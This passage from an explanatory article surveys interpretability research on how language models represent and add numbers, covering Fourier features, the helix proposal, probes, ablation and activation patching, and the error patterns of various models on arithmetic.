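# How language models represent numbers internally: Fourier features, helices and parallel pathways

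## How do researchers find out how a model stores a number?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They represent text as long lists of decimal values. The number 59, for example, becomes a list of a few thousand values, and nobody chose what those values should mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how these internal values produce a model's output. Numbers suit this field well because a sum has one right answer, and a researcher can have a model add every pair of two-digit numbers and compare what happens inside it.

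Research so far has mainly found that models trained on ordinary text store a number partly as an approximate size and partly as a set of remainders, such as whether it is odd and what its last digit is. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some models add with these features. It is much less clear whether models also use them to guess. A person with no time to test whether 7,614,829 is prime can still make a sensible guess from its size and last digit, and language models also answer such questions at once.

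### One pass through the network

A model given the prompt "36+59=" first splits it into tokens, the units of text it reads. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergent Evolution*, so the prompt becomes four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. Other models have shorter ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give 0 to 361 for GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B. Larger numbers break into several tokens and are harder to study, so most experiments use only single-token numbers. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which stay within these ranges, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

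The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A vector is an ordered list of values, and one can also picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The embedding of 59 is the same wherever 59 turns up. It is only a starting point, because the network now passes the four vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard rule, which in simplified form is:

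new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a researcher can split the final vector into the embedding plus one contribution per layer, and study the contributions separately.

An attention layer moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*. The vector at "36" therefore never contains anything about 59, and the model cannot combine the two numbers before the third token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), most of them in layers 9 to 14, copy information about both numbers to the last token, "=". MLP layers 14 to 18 combine it there,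 and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an output.

That output comes from the last step, the unembedding, which converts the final vector at "=" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, the token 95 has the highest probability.

All of this happens in one forward pass, which produces one token. To write a longer reply, the model appends the token to the text and runs again. Research on number features concerns answers produced in a single pass, like the 95 here. Current models can also write out the steps of a calculation and read them back on later passes, or write a short program and run it, and findings about single-pass answers do not describe those processes.

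### Remainders and circles

The remainder of a number on division by some modulus is its residue: 17 has residue 7 modulo 10, since 17 = 10 + 7. Residues wrap around. Counting upward, the last digit runs from 0 to 9 and starts again, much as the hour hand of a clock returns to 12, and this makes a circle a natural way to draw them. On a circle of period *T*, the number *n* sits at the point

(cos 2π*n*/*T*, sin 2π*n*/*T*)

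which means that each step from one integer to the next turns the hand by one *T*-th of a full circle. Two numbers land on the same point exactly when they have the same residue modulo *T*.

One circle says little about a number, but several together say a good deal. The interpretability company Goodfire uses 17 as its example in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a study of Llama 3.1 8B. The number has one position on each of four circles:

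| Period of the circle | Position of 17 | Coordinates | Angle between consecutive integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (−1, 0) | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | (−0.31, −0.95) | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | (0.48, 0.88) | 3.6° |

The period-2 "circle" is two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The period-100 circle alone can distinguish every number from 0 to 99, so why a model would use the other circles is an open question. Goodfire guesses that large circles are imprecise. On the period-100 circle, 16, 17 and 18 are spaced only 3.6° apart, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish, but on the period-2 circle 17 is directly opposite 16 and 18. The four circles together still can't distinguish 17 from 117, because both numbers have the same position on every circle. To tell them apart, a model also needs some record of size.

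Researchers use the term Fourier feature for a part of a representation that varies with the number as a sine or cosine with a fixed period. The two coordinates of a circle are usually spread across all the entries in the model's vector, because the circle can lie at any angle in a space of thousands of dimensions. Nobody will see it by reading the entries one by one.

### What a Fourier transform detects

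The discrete Fourier transform finds repeating patterns of this kind without anyone having to know where they lie. Suppose a model has single tokens for the numbers 0 to *N*−1. Pick one entry of the embedding and write down its value for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on, which gives a sequence of *N* values. Now take a wave of some period, say 10, and multiply the sequence by it, number by number, and add up the products. If the sequence rises and falls in step with the wave, the products reinforce each other and the total is large. If it does not, they mostly cancel. (The actual calculation uses a sine and a cosine together, so that it does not matter where in its cycle the pattern starts.) Fu and colleagues do this for all the entries at once. With e(*n*) for the embedding of *n*, they compute

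F = (1/√*N*) Σ e(*n*) · exp(−2πi*n*/*T*)

where the sum runs over all *n* from 0 to *N*−1, and they take the squared length of F as the power at period *T*.

The transform runs along the number line, not over time or positions in a sentence. A spike at period 10 is a peak in power relative to neighbouring periods, and it means that something in the embeddings tends to repeat every ten numbers. Zhou and colleagues found such spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. A wave that repeats every 2.5 numbers also repeats every 5, so its value at a whole number depends only on the remainder when that number is divided by 5.

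### Three grades of evidence

A spike in the Fourier spectrum shows that a pattern exists, but not that the model uses it. Much of the disagreement about number representations is over how much more than this a given experiment shows. It helps to sort experiments by whether they show that a pattern is visible, that a probe can read it, or that intervening on it changes the model's answer.

Visible patterns, such as spectral spikes and most results from the logit lens, are the weakest evidence. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. Zhou and colleagues used it on a GPT-2-XL model they had fine-tuned on addition problems. Between layers 20 and 30 of its 48 layers, the readout was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right sum. They also applied the unembedding to the output of single layers. For "Put together 15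 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all the even numbers, consistent with the answer, 108. These results are suggestive, but intermediate vectors may not be in the format that the unembedding requires, and Barez and colleagues stress that the lens recovers information from a vector without testing what the network does with it.

A spike in a model's embeddings might reflect little more than how common each number is. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in a body of web text, took the Fourier transform of the counts, and found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 there too.

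A linear probe is a stricter test. Researchers train a simple classifier on a model's internal vectors, here to identify a number's residue, and then test it on numbers it wasn't trained on. Fu and colleagues trained two networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. One was a transformer, which has attention and MLP layers and is the design nearly all current language models use. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. Both developed the spikes. Fu and colleagues scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect score. Probes on the transformer's embeddings scored 96 for odd against even and 85 for the residue modulo 10. Probes on the LSTM's embeddings stayed at chance for every modulus, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

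If numbers are sorted into ten groups by last digit, a spike at period 10 guarantees only that the groups have different averages. A linear probe needs the groups to be separable, and in the LSTM the members of each group were so scattered that the groups overlapped. A probe that works does imply periodic power, because Fu and colleagues proved that no linear probe can beat chance when there is no power at a period or its harmonics (the shorter waves that fit a whole number of times into it). A working probe also provides information about how the numbers are arranged.

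Probes have two well-known weaknesses. A flexible probe may succeed through its own capacity to fit patterns, so careful studies also train it on randomly assigned labels and report the difference in performance. The more serious weakness, described by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, is that the probe is separate from the model, so it may find a property that the model's later layers ignore, perhaps because the property is left over from earlier processing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming them with causal tests.

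In a causal intervention, the researcher changes part of the model's internal state and checks whether its answer changes as predicted. This gives stronger evidence than a probe does because the model's own later layers produce the result, rather than an added classifier.

The simplest intervention is ablation. Researchers overwrite a component's output with zeros or with its average value, or remove only the part that carries a certain feature. Zhou and colleagues removed specific features from their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which got 99.74% of test sums right before the intervention. When they filtered the slow waves, which have long periods, out of the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 35.89%. The errors were typically 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right but the size of the answer was wrong. When they filtered the fast waves out of the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78.36% and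 the errors were all smaller than 6. General damage to the network would also have lowered accuracy, but it would hardly have produced two such different kinds of mistake, each predicted by the hypothesis, so the experiment is convincing for this model.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. To find out where GPT-J holds the first number of "36+59=", a researcher runs that prompt and saves the vector at "36" after some layer. The researcher then runs "21+59=", whose answer is 80, but overwrites the vector at "21" with the saved one. If the score for 95 rises, the saved vector carried what the model needed to tell 36 from 21. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this measure over 100 pairs of prompts. Inserting the saved vector shows only where the model holds the number, so they also inserted a vector rebuilt from a mathematical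 formula for the number, to test whether the formula describes how the model stores it.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a piece of the correct run into a wrong one tests whether that piece is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a piece of a wrong run into the correct one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, for example when either of two components can do a job alone. Spoiling one of them then changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. Real networks do contain backup components that compensate when another fails, though usually only in part.

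Even a successful intervention is evidence only about the prompts that the researchers tried, and it can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. Goodfire changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a question about months by moving the internal sum around its circles, but only after enlarging the circles to many times their natural size. Goodfire calls its account incomplete. Newer tools (cross-layer transcoders and the attribution graphs built from them) split a network into finer parts, but their results need the same kind of check.

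### Logical uncertainty

A model can add two-digit numbers in one pass, but it cannot answer many other questions that way, even when their answers are equally definite. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about a statement whose truth is already settled by logic or arithmetic but which the reasoner has not worked out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

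*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer running a known program to distinguish logical uncertainty from the ordinary kind. Someone may be unsure of the program's output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, which they cannot resolve by thinking. But they may also know the input and still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which they could work out by thinking alone but have not.

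Three examples recur in this literature: a very distant digit of π, whether a large number is prime, and what a program prints. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10^100th digit of π, which nobody can compute, and observes that most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random. *New report* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute notice about a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output.

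Standard probability theory doesn't allow for any of this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then that fact follows from any true statement, including 1+1=2, so a consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. In effect, the rule requires reasoners to finish every calculation before they assign any probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to unproved statements and improves them over time, but they describe it as impractical.

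A reasoner with little time has to rely on heuristics, quick rules that narrow down or guess an answer without computing it fully. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives an example. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. Among numbers of about that size, roughly one in ln 7614829 is prime, or about 6%. The number is odd, which doubles the chance. It is not divisible by 3, which multiplies the chance by 3/2, or by 5, which multiplies it by 5/4. Kosoy arrives at about 22% (without intermediate rounding, it is nearer 24%). At those odds, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1 in 11, so one should take it, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099. The estimate was still good for the few seconds it took, and it used only the number's size and its remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5.

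A language model that has to answer in a single pass can take only a limited number of steps. GPT-J uses the same 28 layers to add 2+2 as to judge whether a seven-digit number is prime. If such a model does better than chance on a question it cannot compute in so few steps, either it memorised the answer during training or it relied on some property of the number that is easier to compute. The obvious candidates are the number's size and its remainders after division.

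## What are Fourier features, and how do they help a model add?

A number's approximate size and its remainders are enough to identify it. For example, if we know that 15 + 93 lies between 104 and 112 and ends in 8, it must be 108. Zhou and colleagues were the first to find a pretrained language model, one trained on general text, adding in roughly this way. Researchers had already seen Fourier features in small networks trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap around. There was less reason to expect periodic features in a model doing ordinary addition, where sums do not wrap around.

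### Teaching GPT-2-XL to add

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which means they trained it further, using only addition questions. The model has a single token for each integer up to 520, so they limited the two numbers to 260 each to make every answer fit in one token. Each pair of numbers appeared in one of five wordings, such as "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" or "Put together 15 and 93." After training on 27,400 of these questions, the model correctly answered all but about nine of 3,420 others it had not trained on.

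The test pairs were new, so the model can't have memorised them during fine-tuning. The answer in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL also looks more calculated than recalled, because it is roughly right some layers before it is exact. A memorised sum might instead appear suddenly, since other researchers had found a single MLP layer in a language model that turns a country into its capital.

### Approximation and classification

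Zhou and colleagues applied the unembedding to the output of individual layers for the prompt "Put together 15 and 93" and found two patterns in the scores.

In the first pattern, called approximation, the layer gives higher scores to numbers closer to 108, whatever their last digits. Most MLP layers do this to some degree.

In the second pattern, classification, a layer gives high scores to every number that has the same remainder as 108 when divided by some modulus, however far the number is from 108. For example, the MLP in layer 33 gives high scores to even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 gives them to numbers with remainder 8 modulo 10 (8, 18, 28 and so on). The attention in layer 40 gives high scores to numbers with the same remainders as 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10, and nearly all the other attention layers also classify in some way.

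The Fourier transform can measure the two patterns. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the scores of the possible answers from 0 to 520, where the wave with index *k* repeats every 520/*k* numbers. With *k* = 1 the wave rises and falls once over the whole range, with *k* = 52 it repeats every 10 numbers, and with *k* = 260 it alternates between even and odd. They called waves with *k* below 50 low-frequency and the rest high-frequency, so the period-10 wave narrowly counts as high-frequency.

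On average across the test questions, only a few of the fast waves were strong in the last 15 layers, with periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Each of these periods fits a whole number of times into 10, so the wave's height at a given number depends only on that number's last digit. The MLP layers also had strong slow waves, which the attention layers lacked.

### How a few waves single out 108

The final scores are the sum of what the layers contribute, so the waves add up too. For this question, Zhou and colleagues added only the five largest waves in the final scores, and the total was highest at 108.

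A simplified version shows how this can happen. Take five waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5, 10 and 520, give them all the same height, and let them all peak at 108. A wave of period *T* then adds

cos(2π(*n* − 108)/*T*)

to the score of the candidate answer *n*. The totals for a few candidates are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 2.5 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
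| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 107 or 109 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.9999 | 0.31 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.9997 | 1.81 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 4.99 |
| 208 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.355 | 4.35 |

The fast waves clearly separate 108 from its neighbours, but not from 118 or 208, which end in the same digit. Only the slow wave separates those from 108, and when the waves have equal heights the difference is tiny, with 118 scoring less than 0.01 below 108. A model that adds reliably therefore needs stronger slow waves or extra waves of intermediate length. If these waves are slightly off, the most likely wrong answers are 98 and 118.

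The slow wave has only one peak between 0 and 520, so in principle it could identify 108 alone, but the peak is so broad that 109 scores 0.9999 of the maximum. A model sets the position of a peak by mixing a sine and a cosine in the right proportion. For a period of 520, each step along the number line is only 0.69° of the cycle, so an error of more than about a third of a degree would move the highest score from 108 to a neighbour. For a period of 2, the even numbers still score highest unless the error exceeds 90°. Zhou and colleagues make the same point by counting classes. The model has to choose between 2 options with a period-2 wave and between 520 with a period-520 wave.

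They checked this by running the fine-tuned model with only one wave left in the outputs of its layers. With only the period-2 wave, its answers were correctly even or odd 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, it missed the exact sum about 96.5% of the time, but its answers formed a bell curve around the correct one, which is close enough if faster waves can determine the last digit.

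### Filtering waves out of the network

The main causal test was to delete one group of waves at a time. Let *x* be the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, *W* the part of the unembedding that scores numbers, *F* the Fourier transform, and *B* a matrix that picks out the waves to delete. The filter replaces *x* with the vector *y* that is closest to *x* among those for which

*B F W y* = 0

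In other words, it makes the smallest change to the layer's output that stops the layer from contributing those waves to the scores. Zhou and colleagues applied the filter to all the MLP layers, to all the attention layers, or to both, and gave the model the test again:

| Waves removed | Removed from | Validation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0073 | 99.74% |
| Slow | Attention and MLP | 4.0842 | 5.94% |
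| Slow | Attention | 0.0352 | 99.12% |
| Slow | MLP | 2.1399 | 35.89% |
| Fast | Attention and MLP | 1.8598 | 27.08% |
| Fast | Attention | 0.5943 | 78.36% |
| Fast | MLP | 0.1213 | 98.10% |

The MLP layers need their slow waves, and the attention layers need their fast ones. Removing the fast waves from the MLP layers or the slow waves from the attention layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. These two removals serve as a control, because they also interfere with every MLP or every attention layer. There are 49 slow waves below the cutoff and 211 fast ones above it, so deleting the fast waves from the MLP layers removed over four times as many waves as deleting the slow ones, yet did far less harm. The amount removed therefore can't explain the difference in harm.

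This explanation also fits the two kinds of wrong answer. Without slow waves from the MLP layers, the model has little left to distinguish 108 from 98, 118, 158 or 208, which explains the errors of 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves from the attention layers, the scores around 108 form a broad hump. The errors then stayed below 6, about as expected, because moving up or down by at most 5 is enough to reach any last digit.

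The two kinds of layer divide the work less strictly than the accuracy column suggests. Loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer, went up about fivefold when the slow waves were removed from the attention layers and about seventeenfold when the fast waves were removed from the MLP layers. Out of 3,420 test questions, the number of wrong answers rose from 9 to about 30 in the first case and about 65 in the second. Removing the fast waves from both kinds of layer brought accuracy down to 27.08%, much lower than either removal did separately, so the MLP layers must carry some information about the last digit that partly makes up for losing the attention layers' share. Both kinds of layer also help estimate the answer's size. The preprint by Zhou and colleagues credited this approximation mainly to the MLP layers, and the published version adds that attention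 contributes.

It is also unclear where the model computes the remainders. The analysis concerns the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. An attention layer could help compute the remainder there, or it could copy a remainder that an MLP layer computed earlier in the prompt, such as at the position of "93", where both numbers are already available. Filtering the attention layer's output would do the same damage in either case.

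Results from GPT-J suggest that attention layers may not compute the remainders in every model. GPT-J's attention heads mainly copy the two numbers to the last position, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that restoring just 17 of the 448 heads had 80% of the effect of restoring all of them. In their account, the MLP layers build both the size and the remainders of the sum, as parts of a structure called a helix. Both models could still use slow waves for size and fast waves for the last digit, even if they compute them in different layers.

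### Beyond the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning on thousands of sums might have created the mechanism, so Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 (a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters) without fine-tuning. Neither could do the task without solved examples in the prompt. Given four examples, they could attempt it, and the outputs of their last 15 layers contained strong waves with the same periods, about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

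Zhou and colleagues consider this strong evidence that both models add with Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the results preliminary, which seems fairer, because nobody tested these two models by filtering out the waves. Fu and colleagues later criticised the 2024 study for relying on spectra, but this applies much more to the GPT-J and Phi-2 results than to the filtering experiment.

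The waves also appear when the question is written differently and when the task is multiplication. Zhou and colleagues found them again when they wrote the sums in a bare notation with the plus sign at the end ("15,93+"). They also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to multiply, with products up to 10,000. The model reached only 74.58% accuracy, but its layers produced waves with the same periods as in addition, plus one with a period of about 3.3. That period is a third of 10, so this wave also depends only on the last digit.

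Later studies have looked for such waves in newer models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like representations of numbers across the layers of six models from three families. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) examined embeddings in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In most of these models, a probe built from sine and cosine waves could read the exact number from its embedding almost every time.

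They also adjusted the embeddings of four number tokens (0, 4, 977 and 999) that their probe had decoded incorrectly in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters. After the four embeddings were changed to fit the wave pattern of the others, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is causal evidence from a more recent model than GPT-2-XL, although it covers only four tokens.

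The same study found an exception in OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of sums wrong when adding pairs of numbers below 500. Kadlčík and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt how far the conclusions from GPT-2-XL generalise. They examined only the embeddings, so OLMo 2 32B may still build up periodic features in its later layers. But a model can evidently add very well without starting from strongly periodic embeddings.

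### Errors that are multiples of 10

Without fine-tuning, GPT-J and Phi-2 make many addition mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73% of Phi-2's differed from the right one by a multiple of 10. If errors of different sizes were about equally common, only around 10% would. Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-XL model on addition alone. It never developed the fast waves, and its wrong answers were usually off by 1 or 2.

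Zhou and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM-2 from Google, which outsiders can query but not inspect internally. All the errors of the two OpenAI models were multiples of 10, and so were 87% of PaLM-2's. They proposed that Fourier features play a critical role in these models too.

A model whose fast waves work but whose slow waves are a little off should make errors of this kind, and they resemble the errors of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL after it lost the slow waves in its MLP layers. But they are much weaker evidence than that filtering experiment, in which the researchers chose which waves to remove and so knew what caused the errors. With a closed model, researchers see only the errors and have to infer the cause. At least two other mechanisms could also get the last digit right while making mistakes elsewhere, and they would fit the errors equally well.

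The model may store each decimal digit separately. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of anywhere from four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. They say that a model asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. OpenAI's GPT-4o made similar errors when adding 15 numbers. Levy and Geva explain these errors by proposing that the model represents each digit separately, so the tens digit can be wrong while the units digit is right, and this explanation doesn't require a slow wave for the size of the whole sum.

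The other possibility is a mistake in carrying. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time from the left. To write a digit, it has to anticipate what the columns to the right will carry over. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

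Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so for the hundreds digit Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and the carry makes it 6, giving a total of 651. If noise in the network pushed the estimate of Φ above 2, the model would write 7 instead, and with the other digits correct its answer would be 751, which is 100 too high.

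Noise is fairly unlikely to change the carry if the estimate Φ is 1.51, which is far from a whole number. When Φ is 0.98 or 1.03, a little noise is enough, and Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's errors clustered around such values. In their mechanism, a wrong carry produces an error of 10, 100 or 1,000. The mechanism also predicts which sums will go wrong, but the percentages for GPT-4 and PaLM-2 can't be used to test that prediction.

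Carrying also accounts for many errors in larger and more recent models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and write only the answer. They looked for two kinds of mistake. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, it adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways by a few digits. Together, these explained 87.9% of the errors made by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those made by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 92.4% of those made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

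Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. GPT-5 splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues could explain these results without assuming anything about waves. The results do not rule out Fourier features, since a model could use them within each token and still misjudge a carry between tokens. But they mean that a model's errors on long sums may have more to do with how its tokens line up than with how it represents numbers.

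Error patterns also vary between families of models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. A random wrong digit would match in 4 cases out of 9, or 44.4%. Llama-3.2-3B matched in only 45.2% of cases and Google's Gemma 4 E2B in 44.0%, both about chance. But these two models also solved far fewer of the problems, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to show. Qwen3.5-2B's result could be a sign that it tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, as a strong period-2 wave would allow. To test whether it stores parity separately, Bolton and colleagues propose patching its activations between problems whose answers differ in parity.

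## In what sense do models store numbers on a helix?

A helix is the shape of a coiled spring, which circles as it climbs steadily. When numbers are placed along a helix, a number's position around the circle gives a remainder, and its height gives its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B store numbers similarly, but with several circles instead of one.

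The waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL describe what its layers add to the scores of possible answers. The helix describes an earlier stage, after the model has read 27 and 48 but before it adds them. It is also a more exact proposal, because researchers can use its formula to rebuild the vector for 27 and patch it into the model.

### The formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined GPT-J's residual stream for the integers 0 to 360, taken after the first layer, which they call layer 0. A Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A number's position along the first of these directions increases almost linearly from 0 to 99, then jumps sharply at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to store three-digit numbers differently, so the study concentrates on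 sums of numbers from 0 to 99.

The formula combines the line and the circles:

helix(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

*B*(*a*) needs no fitting, since its nine values can be calculated for any number. For 27 they are 27, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.13 and 0.99. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine values vary. A shape with one line and one circle is an ordinary helix. With four circles sharing a line, the shape needs nine dimensions, too many to draw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalized helix.

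*C* is a matrix with nine columns, one for each value in *B*(*a*). Each column is a direction in the residual stream, and multiplying *B*(*a*) by *C* scales each direction by its matching value and adds the results. Fitting *C* for a given layer starts with the vectors at the position of the first number, which PCA compresses to 100 dimensions each. Linear regression then finds the coefficients that best reproduce the compressed vectors from *B*(*a*), and reversing the compression gives *C*. The "nine parameters" of the helix are therefore the nine values for each number. *C* has 900 fitted coefficients per layer, which are used to reproduce a hundred vectors of 100 entries each.

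The evidence for the four periods is uneven. Periods 2, 5 and 10 came from the spectrum, although the peak at 2 disappears when the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360. Kantamneni and Tegmark distrusted the slow waves in the spectrum, and chose period 100 partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They treat the spectrum as preliminary evidence and base their conclusion on interventions.

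### Does the model add with the rebuilt vector?

Patching in the real vector for the first number raised the correct answer's score in GPT-J by an average of 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in the vector rebuilt from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much.

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with other compact descriptions to test whether nine values could describe a hundred numbers well in almost any form. One kept the nine strongest principal components of the real vector. No other nine directions preserve more of the variation among the vectors, yet this raised the score by only 6.13, so much of that variation must matter little for addition. A polynomial with the terms *a*, *a*², and so on up to *a*⁹ raised the score by 3.09. Such a curve can follow a number's size but not its last digit, which repeats every ten numbers.

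The circles without the line reached 6.83, nearly matching the full helix. Adding the line turns the circles into a helix, but here it accounts for only about 5% of the effect. For numbers below 100, the period-100 circle already encodes a number's size, and its sine direction in *C* overlaps with the direction of the line. The evidence for circles is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a strict helix.

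They also checked for overfitting. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the formula for 27 had to reproduce another number's vector, the rebuilt vectors had no useful effect. When they fitted *C* on 80% of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20%, the helix still beat PCA. They also fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle to all the numbers that do not end in 3, and looked at where the numbers ending in 3 fell. The real vector for 93 landed between those for 89 and 95, roughly where it should be.

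Finally, they removed only the helix directions from the vector, which damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Since the helix is also nearly sufficient on its own, GPT-J is very unlikely to be using another copy of the number at that position to add. The fits work much better after layer 0 than on the raw embeddings, so the first layer evidently helps prepare the representation.

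Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for the numbers being added. In both models, the helix and the circles beat the PCA and polynomial versions at most of the sizes tested.

### Tasks other than addition

If the helix were GPT-J's complete record of a number, it should work equally well for any question about that number. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on five more tasks. The second column gives the rise in the right answer's score with the real vector, and the other columns show what share of that rise each substitute achieved, always at its best layer:

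| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| *x* − *a* = 0, find *x* | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

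The helix beats PCA on addition, subtraction and telling odd from even, though in the odd-even task even the real vector had little effect. It does worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation. In the division task the polynomial ties with the helix, which makes sense because the answer depends mostly on the number's size, and a smooth curve describes that well enough.

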